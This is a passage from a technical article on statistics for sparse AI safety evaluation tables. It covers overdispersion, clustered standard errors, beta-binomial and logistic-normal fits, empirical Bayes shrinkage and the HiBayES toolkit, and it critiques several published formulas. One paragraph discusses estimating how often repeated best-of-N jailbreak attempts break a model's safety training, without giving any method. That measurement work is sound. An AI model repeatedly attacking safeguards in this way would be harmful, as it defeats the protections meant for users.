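The weights depend on $\rho$, which the analyst doesn't know yet. J. C. Kleinman proposed a way round this in 1973, and Young-Xu and Chan set out the steps. The analyst starts with simple weights, either $w_i = n_i$ or $w_i = 1$, and computes the weighted rate $\hat p$ and the weighted spread $S = \sum w_i(\hat p_i-\hat p)^2$. With $w$ for the sum of the weights and $A = \sum \frac{w_i}{n_i}\left(1-\frac{w_i}{w}\right)$, the moment estimate is

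$$\hat\rho = \frac{S - \hat p(1-\hat p)\,A}{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left[\sum w_i\left(1-\frac{w_i}{w}\right) - A\right]}.$$

If $\hat\rho$ is negative, it is set to zero. It then determines new weights, which give the final rate. Christy Chuang-Stein later suggested repeating the cycle until the estimates stop changing. For categories of equal size, the formula reduces to Pearson's estimate. Young-Xu and Chan's printed version of this special case mistakenly divides by $m$ instead of $m-1$, which would give 0.37 instead of 0.40 for the invented table.

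D. A. Williams used the same weights for logistic regression in 1982, so that the failure rate can also depend on known features such as the language of the prompt. He chose $\rho$ to make the weighted Pearson statistic match its degrees of freedom. For a single overall rate the condition is

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i-n_i\hat\mu)^2}{n_i\,\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)\,\big(1+(n_i-1)\rho\big)} = m-1,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the weighted rate. The left side falls as $\rho$ rises, so a few trial values are enough to find the solution.

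Young-Xu and Chan print the counts for all 41 of their patient groups, which range from 12 to 186 people, so anyone can try these methods on real data. The first and last rows below are their own results, and the middle two come from applying the formulas above to their counts.

| Method | Share who stopped treatment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, one common rate | 3.70% | 0.34 points |
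| Pearson's correction, $\phi$ = 2.49 | 3.70% | 0.54 points |
| Kleinman's or Williams's weights, $\rho$ = 0.021 | 3.49% | 0.56 points |
| Beta-binomial by maximum likelihood, $\rho$ = 0.027 | 3.44% | 0.59 points |

Pearson's correction accounts for four fifths of the full beta-binomial model's increase in the standard error. Most of the change in the rate comes from the weights. Nine of the 12 groups with 30 or fewer patients had no withdrawals, so giving small groups more weight lowers the average. These groups are much larger than the categories in a typical safety evaluation, so the close agreement supports pooling sparse tables less strongly.

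The weights also affect what the average measures. If an evaluator deliberately wrote more prompts for the hazards that matter most, Kleinman's weights would remove most of the extra influence those hazards were meant to have on the average.

### Clustered standard errors

People who evaluate language models usually make this correction under another name. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought clustered standard errors over from the social sciences in 2024, and much of the current practice follows it. The paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger imagined population. When questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, it assumes that the groups are independent of each other but allows any correlation inside them. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ for the average score, the formula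 is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2.$$

The formula looks quite different from Pearson's, but for equal categories the two agree once the clustered version includes its usual correction for a limited number of clusters, $m/(m-1)$. If a failure scores 1, then $\bar s = \hat p$. For each cluster, the inner sum is the total deviation, $y_c - n\hat p$. Since $N = mn$, the corrected formula becomes

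$$\frac{m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_c (y_c-n\hat p)^2}{m^2n^2} = \frac{\sum_c (y_c-n\hat p)^2}{m(m-1)n^2}.$$

The squared standard error from Pearson's method is

$$\hat\phi\,\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{mn} = \frac{\sum_c (y_c-n\hat p)^2}{(m-1)\,n\hat p(1-\hat p)}\cdot\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{mn} = \frac{\sum_c (y_c-n\hat p)^2}{m(m-1)n^2}.$$

Both give a standard error of 0.059 for the invented table. The paper's formula omits the $m/(m-1)$ factor and gives 0.058. The omission is minor with 20 categories, but with two it makes the standard error 29% too small.

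The binomial variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ cancels in the last line, leaving the ordinary standard error computed from 20 category proportions, each treated as a single measurement. The overall error bar therefore doesn't depend on the binomial model or on an estimate of $\rho$. The number of categories also limits the precision, because extra responses per category reduce the noise in each of the 20 measurements but not the real differences between them.

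The paper reports how much clustering changes the standard error on three real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, had a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Setting $1+(n-1)\rho$ equal to the squared ratio gives a $\rho$ of about 0.28 for MGSM, roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. The DROP and RACE-H values are less exact because their passages have different numbers of questions. A value of $\rho$ borrowed from even a similar test could therefore be far off.

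To compare two models on the same prompts, the paper recommends applying the clustered formula to the differences between their scores. In the seven small categories from Li and colleagues' refusal study, GPT-4o's failure rate averages 7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.3's. Treating the two models' results as unrelated gives this gap a standard error of 13 points. Using the seven differences lowers it to 9.5, because both models did badly on specialized advice and part of that shared difficulty cancels. The 95% interval still runs from −16 to 30 points, so seven categories can't show which model fails less often.

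Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* (2024) presented the paper's recommendations to a wider audience, and software has since made the correction easier to apply. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single responses. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) similarly groups repeated runs by input and resamples the inputs. For the invented table, resampling the 20 categories many times gives a standard error of 0.058, the same as the clustered formula without the factor $m/(m-1)$, so the bootstrap doesn't avoid the problem of having few clusters.

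Chandrahas checks the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets. With that many trials, an estimate of 95% coverage has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the check could miss a modest shortfall. Chandrahas also reanalyses published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, and finds that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. Chandrahas calls this an upper bound because a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive. But the analysis ignores clustering: it treats all the questions as independent, although MMLU groups them by subject. Allowing for clustering could widen the error bars and make more of the gaps insignificant.

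### A simulated test with clustered questions

Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered formula on simulated benchmarks and concluded that it fails when there are few questions. They generated each benchmark in three steps:

- They drew an overall success rate $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and a concentration $\kappa$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
- They drew a success rate for each cluster from Beta($\kappa\theta$, $\kappa(1-\theta)$).
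- They gave each cluster five questions, which passed independently at the cluster's rate.

The benchmarks had 10, 30, 100 or 300 questions, grouped into 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters respectively. The setting with 20 clusters has the same shape as the invented table. Each size had as many simulated datasets as in their experiment with independent questions. They compared the coverage of eight methods. The normal approximation, the bootstrap and a Bayesian interval each had a version that ignores clusters and a version that allows for them. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson were included only in their usual forms, which ignore clusters.

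Only the clustered Bayesian method had the right coverage at every benchmark size. On small benchmarks, coverage was too low for the clustered normal approximation, the clustered bootstrap, and the methods that ignore clustering.

Adding questions doesn't fix the methods that ignore clustering, because their standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{\phi}$ however many clusters there are. Averaged over the values of $\kappa$ in this simulation, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval from the plain normal approximation settles at about 72% as the number of clusters grows.

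The clustered normal approximation has a different problem, and part of it comes from the version that Bowyer and colleagues tested. Their formula leaves out $m/(m-1)$, and their multiplier is 1.96 instead of the larger value from the t distribution. Suppose the cluster proportions followed a perfect normal distribution, the best case for this method. The two omissions alone would then reduce its coverage as follows:

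| Clusters | Questions | Best-case coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Increase in width from both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 60% | 9.2 times |
| 6 | 30 | 87% | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 100 | 93% | 1.10 times |
| 60 | 300 | 94% | 1.03 times |

With two clusters, the corrected interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever the clusters have different counts, so it contains the true rate but doesn't narrow it down. Bowyer and colleagues raise a similar objection to t-based intervals, which were more than 1 wide for very small samples in another of their experiments. With 20 clusters, the corrections widen the interval by only 10%, so the objection matters little.

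The corrections don't remove the whole shortfall, because cluster proportions are far from normal, and in this simulation they are unusually extreme. Since $\rho = 1/(\kappa+1)$, about 78% of the simulated benchmarks have a $\rho$ above the invented table's 0.40, and fewer than 2% have a $\rho$ below 0.2. Many clusters therefore contain only passes or only failures. This makes the experiment a severe test of the clustered formula, but hardly any of its benchmarks have clustering as weak as RACE-H's.

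The comparison also favored the Bayesian method. Its priors for $\theta$ and $\kappa$ were the same distributions that generated the data, and its model of the clusters was the true one. A 95% Bayesian interval must then contain the true value in 95% of simulated benchmarks, apart from small computational errors. The main result therefore confirms that the code works, but is little evidence of how well the method would perform on a real evaluation.

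Bowyer and colleagues ran some checks with a mismatched prior. They drew $\theta$ from the same three narrower distributions as in their experiment with independent questions, and also fixed it at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. They describe the Bayesian coverage as close to ideal for the narrower distributions and report much the same pattern for the fixed values. But they always drew $\kappa$ from the same exponential distribution and the cluster rates from a beta distribution, so they never tested a wrong prior on the spread between clusters, which is the harder case for a sparse table.

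Their conclusion that no tailored frequentist methods are readily available also seems too strong. Their experiment left out Kleinman's and Williams's estimators, which are decades old, and the Wilson formula with an effective sample size, which takes one extra line of arithmetic.

For a table like the invented one, the corrected pooled interval is probably somewhat too narrow. If the category rates follow the beta distribution fitted earlier, with a mean of 0.16 and a $\rho$ of 0.40, an approximation that allows for skewness puts the interval's coverage a little above 90%. The misses are mostly in the dangerous direction, with the whole interval below the true failure rate. This can happen when the sampled categories include no badly failing ones, which makes both the estimated rate and its standard error too low.

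Pooling also doesn't narrow the intervals for individual categories. Narrowing them requires a model of how the rates are distributed. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fit such a model to repeated runs of language models, where they also find more variation than the binomial predicts. Adding a single concentration parameter markedly improved the fit on both of their benchmarks, a mathematics competition and a test of tool use.

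## Fitting a distribution of category rates by maximum likelihood

A single fit of a model for how failure rates vary between categories gives the overall rate, the spread of the rates, and an improved estimate for each category that draws on the results of the others. However, the analyst must assume a shape for the distribution of rates, such as the beta.

### The likelihood and its maximum

In the beta-binomial model, the probability of a whole table is the product of the probabilities of its counts. Maximum likelihood looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make this product largest. The beta functions in the formula expand into simple factors when $n$ is a whole number, so the logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

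$$\ell(\alpha,\beta) = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\Big[F_j\ln(\alpha+j) + G_j\ln(\beta+j) - m\ln(\alpha+\beta+j)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the number of categories, $F_j$ is the number with more than $j$ failures, and $G_j$ is the number with more than $j$ passes. In the invented table, the $F$ values are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the $G$ values are 19, 19, 18, 16 and 12. The fit needs no other information from the table.

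No formula gives the maximum directly, so a computer starts from a guess, usually the moment estimates, and adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to increase $\ell$ until its slope is zero in both directions. A spreadsheet can now do this in seconds, but in 1948 Skellam needed printed tables of a special function, and a later author used an iterative graphical procedure (Tripathi, Gupta and Gurland, 1994, *Estimation of Parameters in the Beta Binomial Model*).

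For the invented table, the maximum is at $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\beta = 1.52$, giving an overall failure rate of 0.166 and a $\rho$ of 0.35. The curvature of $\ell$ at its peak measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away, and it gives standard errors of 0.058 for the overall rate and 0.16 for $\rho$. The standard error for the overall rate is almost the same as the 0.059 from pooling. The one for $\rho$ is large, and it isn't a very good guide either, because the likelihood is lopsided. A better 95% interval for $\rho$ is 0.11 to 0.67, which includes every value whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

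### The shortcut through raw proportions

A tempting shortcut is to compute each category's observed proportion and fit a beta distribution to the 20 proportions. This counts sampling noise as real variation between categories. The variance of an observed proportion is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i) = \mu(1-\mu)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

so a beta distribution matched to the mean and variance of the proportions estimates the whole bracket instead of $\rho$. On the invented table it gives 0.52, compared with 0.40 from the correct moment calculation. If all categories had exactly the same failure rate, the shortcut would still return a $\rho$ of about 0.2 with five responses each. Maximum likelihood on the raw proportions doesn't work at all here. A beta density with $\alpha$ below 1 is infinite at zero, so the 12 clean categories make the likelihood infinite.

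Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, warn against the same shortcut when estimating how often repeated attacks break through a model's safety training, and fit the beta-binomial to the counts instead. In their simulations with 159 harmful queries, a true $\alpha$ of 0.4 and a true $\beta$ of 4, the estimates varied much less with ten attempts per query than with five, and 50 attempts were nearly as good as 1,000. They conclude that a large number of attempts per query is unnecessary, but this depends on having many queries. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so with 20 queries instead of 159 the standard errors would be about 2.8 times as large.

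*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits counts instead of estimated rates, but with a more flexible distribution. Earlier researchers had found the ordinary beta too rigid for the success rates of individual problems and had added a third parameter. They couldn't find a usable likelihood for the counts, so they fitted the distribution to estimated rates in discrete steps. The 2025 paper derives that likelihood and fits the distribution directly to the counts.

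### Testing against one common rate

The common-rate model is the beta-binomial with $\rho = 0$, so the two log-likelihoods are comparable. For the invented table, twice the difference between them is 12.6. A likelihood-ratio test normally compares this statistic to a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the larger model has one extra parameter.

That reference distribution is wrong here because $\rho$ can't be negative in the beta-binomial model, so the value being tested is at the edge of the permitted range. If all categories have the same rate, the counts in about half of large samples will vary slightly less than the binomial predicts. The best-fitting $\rho$ would then be negative if the model allowed it. Because it doesn't, the estimate is 0, the two models coincide, and the statistic is exactly 0. In the other half of samples, the statistic follows the usual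 chi-squared distribution. The correct reference is therefore an equal mixture of a spike at 0 and the chi-squared distribution, which halves the p-value. The 5% threshold drops from 3.84 to 2.71, and an analyst who uses the higher threshold will miss some real overdispersion.

For a statistic of 12.6, the p-value falls from 0.0004 to 0.0002. Either value is strong evidence against a single common rate, but both rely on large-sample theory. With 20 sparse counts, it is safer to simulate many tables with a common failure rate of 16% and count how often the statistic reaches 12.6. The estimate of $\rho$ is only about 2.3 standard errors from zero, but this is a much weaker result because it doesn't account for the lopsided shape of the likelihood.

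### Moments compared with likelihood

The likelihood estimate of $\rho$ is 0.35, compared with a moment estimate of 0.40. The moment method uses squared distances from the mean, so the category with five failures influences it more than it influences the likelihood estimate. A third method, from 1970, matches the mean and the share of zeros and gives 0.31.

Tripathi and colleagues calculated how much precision the simpler methods lose in large samples. Their efficiency measure compares the determinants of the covariance matrices for the two parameters, so a value of 1 means a method is as precise as maximum likelihood. The values below are for an average rate of 0.1 or 0.3 and a $\rho$ of one third, the settings closest to the invented table.

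| Method | 5 responses per group | 10 responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.90 |
| Mean and share of zeros | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| Mean and ratio of ones to zeros | 0.43 to 0.63 | 0.24 to 0.44 |

With five responses per group, the efficiency of the mean and variance never fell below 0.92 in the range they examined. An efficiency of 0.92 makes the joint confidence region for the two parameters only about 4% larger, so precision is a weak reason to prefer maximum likelihood for a table like this one. Better reasons are the test against a common rate, the asymmetric interval for $\rho$, and the ease of handling categories of different sizes. But these efficiencies apply to large numbers of groups, and with 20 groups either method can behave badly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* simulated a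 more complicated beta-binomial model with three ratings per item and reports that valid standard errors could not be calculated in about half of the 250 runs.

### An estimate for each category

The fitted distribution describes what an analyst should expect of a category before seeing its results. Bayes' rule then combines this expectation with the category's own count by multiplying the beta density by the binomial probability of $y$ failures in $n$ responses. As a function of $p$, the product is proportional to

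$$p^{\alpha+y-1}(1-p)^{\beta+n-y-1},$$

which is the shape of a Beta($\alpha+y$, $\beta+n-y$) distribution. Its mean is the new estimate:

$$\tilde p = \frac{\alpha+y}{\alpha+\beta+n} = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\cdot\frac{y}{n} + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\cdot\mu.$$

The second form is a weighted average of the category's own proportion and the overall rate. The concentration $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$ acts as a count of extra responses that failed at the overall rate. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it applies Bayes' rule with a prior estimated from the data.

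With the moment values, $\kappa$ is 1.5 and a category's own proportion gets a weight of $5/6.5 = 0.77$. The two fits give nearly the same estimates:

| Failures out of 5 | Raw proportion | Moment fit | Maximum likelihood fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The intervals change more than the estimates. For a category with five passes and no failures, the moment fit gives a Beta(0.24, 6.26) distribution for the failure rate, whose central 95% runs from almost 0 to 0.25. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit from the same data was 0.52.

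The weight $n/(n+\kappa)$ rises with the number of responses, so shrinkage moves small categories more than large ones and can change their ranking. Efron and Morris (1975) show this in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* with infection rates for 36 cities in El Salvador, measured relative to what each city's age distribution would predict. The city with the highest raw value, 0.293, had a large standard error of 0.304, and shrinkage moved it to 0.035 and from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest value had a standard error of 0.039 and moved only from 0.214 to 0.192.

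People sometimes use the formula without estimating $\kappa$. *DIAG* (2026), a method for generating mathematical training data, scores each topic by how often its questions produce usable training pairs. It takes the overall rate from the data but sets $\kappa$ by hand to a small constant. This avoids an unstable estimate, but it means the designer chooses the amount of shrinkage instead of estimating it from the data.

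### Why shrinkage reduces the total error

A raw proportion is correct on average but noisy. Moving it towards the overall rate makes it less noisy and introduces a bias. If the category's own proportion gets weight $w$, the average squared error under the model is

$$w^2\,\frac{\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)}{n} + (1-w)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)\rho.$$

The first term is sampling noise and the second is the bias from treating different categories as alike. At $w=1$ there is no bias. A small reduction in $w$ from 1 cuts the noise in proportion to the reduction, while the bias term grows only with the square of the reduction, so some shrinkage always helps. The best weight is $n/(n+\kappa)$, which is also the weight given by Bayes' rule, and it reduces the average squared error by a fraction $\kappa/(n+\kappa)$ compared with $w=1$.

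For the moment fit, this is only 23%, and a typical error falls from 12.7 percentage points to 11.1. The gain is small because the categories appear to differ so much that results from other categories are little help in estimating the rate for any one of them.

The best-known success of shrinkage involved groups that were much more alike. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 times at bat in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Each player's own average got a weight of 21%. After a transformation that made the noise equal for all players, shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which covers clinical trials split into 10 to 30 subgroups of patients,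 also cites simulations in which shrinkage substantially reduced squared error.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) estimates a language model's accuracy on individual topics by shrinking each topic's result towards a prediction from a regression on other topics, instead of towards a single overall rate. Squared error was substantially lower than with either the topic's result or the regression's prediction alone. The intervals were also narrower than those from estimating each topic separately, and their coverage was close to the stated level.

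Shrinkage reduces the total error across categories, but it can make the estimate for a single category worse. Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, batted .400 at the start of the season and .346 over the remainder. Shrinkage predicted .290, which was slightly further off than his raw average. In the normal model that Efron and Morris use, the shrunken estimate's expected squared error for one extreme group can be several times that of the raw estimate, and the multiple grows with the number of groups. They therefore suggest limiting how many standard errors any estimate may move. One version of this limit keeps 80% of the average benefit and reduces the worst case for a single player from 4.60 times the raw estimate's error to 1.52 times. It predicted .351 for Clemente.

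A cap seems worth having in safety work, where the extreme category is often the one that matters. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a review of empirical Bayes in economics, recommends shrinkage for improving accuracy on average and for selecting groups of the most or least effective treatments, but often recommends different methods for other purposes. A decision about one named hazard is closer to those other purposes.

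### Uncertainty about the fitted distribution

The interval from 0 to 0.25 for a clean category is computed as if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were known, but they are estimated from the same 20 counts. Standard empirical Bayes intervals do not account for the error in these estimates, so they are too narrow.

Moving $\rho$ across its 95% interval shows how much this can matter. At each end, the overall rate takes the value that fits best with that $\rho$:

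| $\rho$ | Overall rate | Estimate after 0 of 5 | Estimate after 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The estimate for the category with five failures could be below one half or above nine tenths, depending on $\rho$, which the table barely determines. A low $\rho$ shrinks the estimates more, so underestimating the spread would make the worst category look much safer.

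Efron and Morris likewise describe the average error calculated as if the spread were known as only a "lower envelope" for what an analyst can achieve. In their normal model with equal noise, an analyst who estimates both the centre and the spread from $k$ groups keeps a fraction $(k-3)/k$ of the possible gain. With 20 groups that fraction is 85%, so a 23% reduction in squared error would become about 20%. The loss in average accuracy is modest, but the uncertainty about a particular category can be severe. Averaging over plausible values of $\rho$ is the natural remedy, and it requires a prior on the spread.

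### Predictions beyond the observed counts

A fitted distribution can also give estimates that an average rate can't, such as how often a randomly chosen category would pass 20 new prompts in a row. For the invented table, the raw proportions give 60%, because the calculation assumes that the 12 clean categories will never fail. The beta-binomial fit gives 42%.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested this kind of extrapolation on reasoning benchmarks, where each group is one problem and the responses are repeated attempts at it. They fitted mixtures of one to four beta distributions to five attempts per problem. They then predicted two quantities for 60 attempts: the chance that all succeed, and the chance that at least one succeeds, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60. The comparison was with direct estimates from 80 recorded attempts. The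 average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Problems | Number per fit | Raw proportions | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The model did best by far on the collection with 3,600 problems, but the collections also differed in their problems and AI models. With five attempts per problem, the selection rule selected a single beta distribution in every fit to the science data, so the improvement there didn't come from the extra flexibility. Tironi and colleagues still recommend direct estimates once there are as many attempts as the quantity being estimated involves, because direct estimates don't assume a shape for the distribution.

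Their confidence intervals come from the curvature of the likelihood. On one 30-problem test, the intervals contained the 80-attempt value for all 20 models on all three measures examined. This result is limited support for the intervals, because coverage should be well above 95% in that comparison. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they allow for a different selection of problems, but the reference values came from the same 30 problems.

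### The logistic-normal alternative

The main competitor to the beta-binomial starts with the log-odds of failure, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and gives them a normal distribution:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \eta + \tau z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0,1).$$

The logistic-normal model is a logistic regression with a random effect for each category, and the count is still binomial given $p_i$. It extends easily to features such as the language of a prompt, and to several levels of grouping, such as runs within prompts within categories, which the beta-binomial handles less naturally. But its likelihood has no closed form, so software has to approximate an integral for each category, and the quality of the approximation can affect the results.

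In the logistic-normal model, $\eta$ describes the median category's failure rate, not the average rate across categories. With $\eta = -2.56$ and $\tau = 2$, the average rate is 17% and $\rho$ is 0.33, both close to the beta-binomial fit, but the median category fails only 7% of the time. Converting $\eta$ to a percentage and reporting it as the overall failure rate would understate that rate by more than half here.

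The invented table offers no basis for choosing between the two shapes. The log-likelihood is −24.2 with these logistic-normal values and −24.3 at the beta-binomial maximum. Some conclusions are almost the same under both models, while others change considerably:

| Quantity | Beta-binomial | Logistic-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 5 of 5 | 78% | 79% |
| Estimate after 0 of 5 | 4.4% | 5.5% |
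| Share of categories failing more than half the time | 11% | 10% |
| Share of categories failing less than 1% of the time | 29% | 15% |
| Chance of 20 passes in a row | 42% | 35% |

Claims about very safe categories depend mostly on the chosen shape of the distribution, because five responses per category are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 3%. An evaluator who wants to state how many categories fail less than 1% of the time needs more data per category, whichever model fits best.

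Harrison (2015), in *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion*, fitted each model to data from the other. The simulated data were clutches of five lizard eggs, with about 200 clutches per dataset. The chance of hatching depended on how much prey the mother had eaten, and the true slope on the log-odds scale was 0.6. Under strong overdispersion, the average estimates over 1,000 datasets were:

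| Data generated by | Logistic-normal fit | Beta-binomial fit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-normal model | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Beta-binomial model | 2.2 | 0.62 |

The logistic-normal fits used three lizard populations and the beta-binomial fits used ten, but Harrison found similar patterns in other settings. With more groups, the slope was still inflated but looked more precise. Harrison recommends fitting both models and treating a large disagreement between them as a warning.

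Much of the gap between the estimates, which the paper describes as bias, probably arises because the two models define the slope differently. A logistic-normal slope describes the effect of prey for a given clutch, with its random effect held fixed, while a beta-binomial slope describes the effect on the average hatching rate across clutches, which is smaller on the log-odds scale. A standard approximation divides the first slope by $\sqrt{1+0.35\tau^2}$ to get the second. The simulated data had $\tau = 3$, so the divisor is about 2 and a slope of 0.6 becomes about 0.30, which matches the beta-binomial result. If so, the beta-binomial model correctly estimated a different quantity. The same distinction accounts for at least part of the jump from 0.6 to 2.2.

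In PeerJ's *Review History* (2015), the referees raised another problem with the comparison. The first version fitted the beta-binomial by Bayesian methods and its competitor by maximum likelihood, which confounded the choice of model with the choice of fitting method. One referee asked whether non-Bayesian software could also fit the beta-binomial. The published paper includes non-Bayesian fits, which agree closely with the Bayesian ones.

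For a table with no predictors, there are no such slopes, and the beta-binomial is the simpler choice. If an evaluation includes repeated runs or prompt features, the logistic-normal model is easier to extend, as long as the analyst converts its results back into average failure rates.

### A data-rich example

Birth records from nineteenth-century Saxony show how the same model performs with enough data. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (Hjort, 2026) analyses the number of girls among the first eight children in each of 38,495 families. Each family corresponds to a category and each child to a response.

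Girls make up 48.4% of the children. The variance of the counts is 2.1605, compared with 1.9981 under a common rate, so the dispersion factor is only 1.08. Hjort calculates that detecting a similar spread with 95% probability takes about 4,000 families. The spread is clear in the full dataset, where 264 families have only boys and 161 have only girls, compared with the 192 and 117 that the binomial model predicts.

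With this much data, the method of moments, maximum likelihood and minimising the mismatch between observed and expected counts all give similar results. The estimated standard deviation of the family rates is 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.058. The corresponding $\rho$ is 0.012, with an interval from roughly 0.010 to 0.014. The upper end of the $\rho$ interval is about 1.4 times the lower end, compared with six times for the invented table.

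Shrinkage is also much stronger in the Saxony data, because the families are so similar. The fitted values are $\alpha = 41.2$ and $\beta = 43.8$, which is equivalent to adding 85 children to each family. Hjort applies them to Kristin Lavransdatter, a character in a Norwegian novel who has eight sons. Her raw proportion of girls is 0, but the estimated chance that her next child is a girl is 44%. By comparison, the estimate for a category in the invented table with no failures in five rises from 0 to only 4%.

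Even with this dataset, we can't tell where the extra variation comes from. Hjort also fits a model in which every family has the same long-run rate, but each child's sex depends slightly on that of the previous child, with a correlation of 0.044. The mismatch score against the observed counts is 159 for the binomial model, 13.6 for the beta-binomial and 13.2 for this alternative. Telling the last two apart would require the order of births within each family, which the Saxon tables don't include.

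## Putting a prior on the spread between categories

Empirical Bayes treats the estimated spread as exact, although the invented table is compatible with values of $\rho$ from 0.11 to 0.67. A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on $\rho$, so the result accounts for uncertainty in the spread. The analyst has to choose that prior, and with 20 sparse counts the choice can affect the result more than the data do.

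### Averaging over plausible spreads

Let $L(\mu,\rho)$ be the beta-binomial likelihood of the whole table. With priors $p(\mu)$ and $p(\rho)$ on the overall rate and the intraclass correlation, the posterior distribution of $\rho$ is

$$p(\rho \mid \text{table}) \;\propto\; p(\rho)\int_0^1 L(\mu,\rho)\,p(\mu)\,d\mu.$$

Each value of $\rho$ gives a different shrunken estimate for a category. The Bayesian estimate is the average of these estimates, weighted by the posterior on $\rho$.

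With uniform priors on $\mu$ and $\rho$, the posterior median of $\rho$ for the invented table is about 0.39, with a central 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.68. The estimated failure rate is 5% for a category with no failures and 79% for the category with five. Maximum likelihood gave 4% and 78%, so averaging over $\rho$ hardly changes the estimates, but it does widen the intervals. For the category with five failures, the lower limit is 43% if the maximum likelihood values are treated as exact, and just under 40% after averaging.

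Averaging matters more when the maximum likelihood estimate of the spread is exactly zero, as it is for GPT-5.3 in the refusal study once specialized advice is left out. Every category then gets the overall rate as its estimate, whatever its own count. Six small categories are too little data to conclude that the true rates are identical. Under a continuous prior, $\rho$ has no chance of being exactly zero, so its posterior mean and median are always positive.

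### HiBayES

The most developed version of this approach for AI evaluation is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The paper describes a family of hierarchical models, and the institute provides software that fits them to logs from Inspect, its evaluation tool.

Their simplest example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in two domains, coding and reasoning. It uses the logistic-normal model, with priors on the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds. A sampling algorithm then draws thousands of combinations of parameter values, choosing more probable combinations more often. The average of the draws gives an estimate, and their spread gives an interval.

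The example closest to a sparse safety table uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The institute ran four models on it, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. It planned ten repeats for each task and model, and collected 11,650 observations in total. GPT-4.5-preview had only 789, an average of fewer than five per task. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time.

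Luettgau and colleagues fitted binomial and beta-binomial models to these results and compared them using WAIC, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. The beta-binomial did better, and they recommend it for evaluations of agents.

The comparison is narrower than their description suggests. They describe the binomial model as having no separate success probability for each task, which would make this a test of whether success rates differ between tasks, but the model's equations include a task effect. The beta-binomial adds variation on top of that effect, so its advantage points to variation that the task, the AI model, the difficulty level and the reasoning effort don't together explain. For example, one AI model might always solve a task that another never solves.

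The paper says that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement presents smaller datasets as a practical benefit. None of the paper's examples tests that claim about small samples on a table like the invented one. GAIA has few attempts per task but more than a thousand groups of attempts, which together determine the concentration well. The other two examples have at least 257 responses in every group. The paper also reports no simulations of how often the intervals contain a known true value.

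### What the HiBayES priors imply

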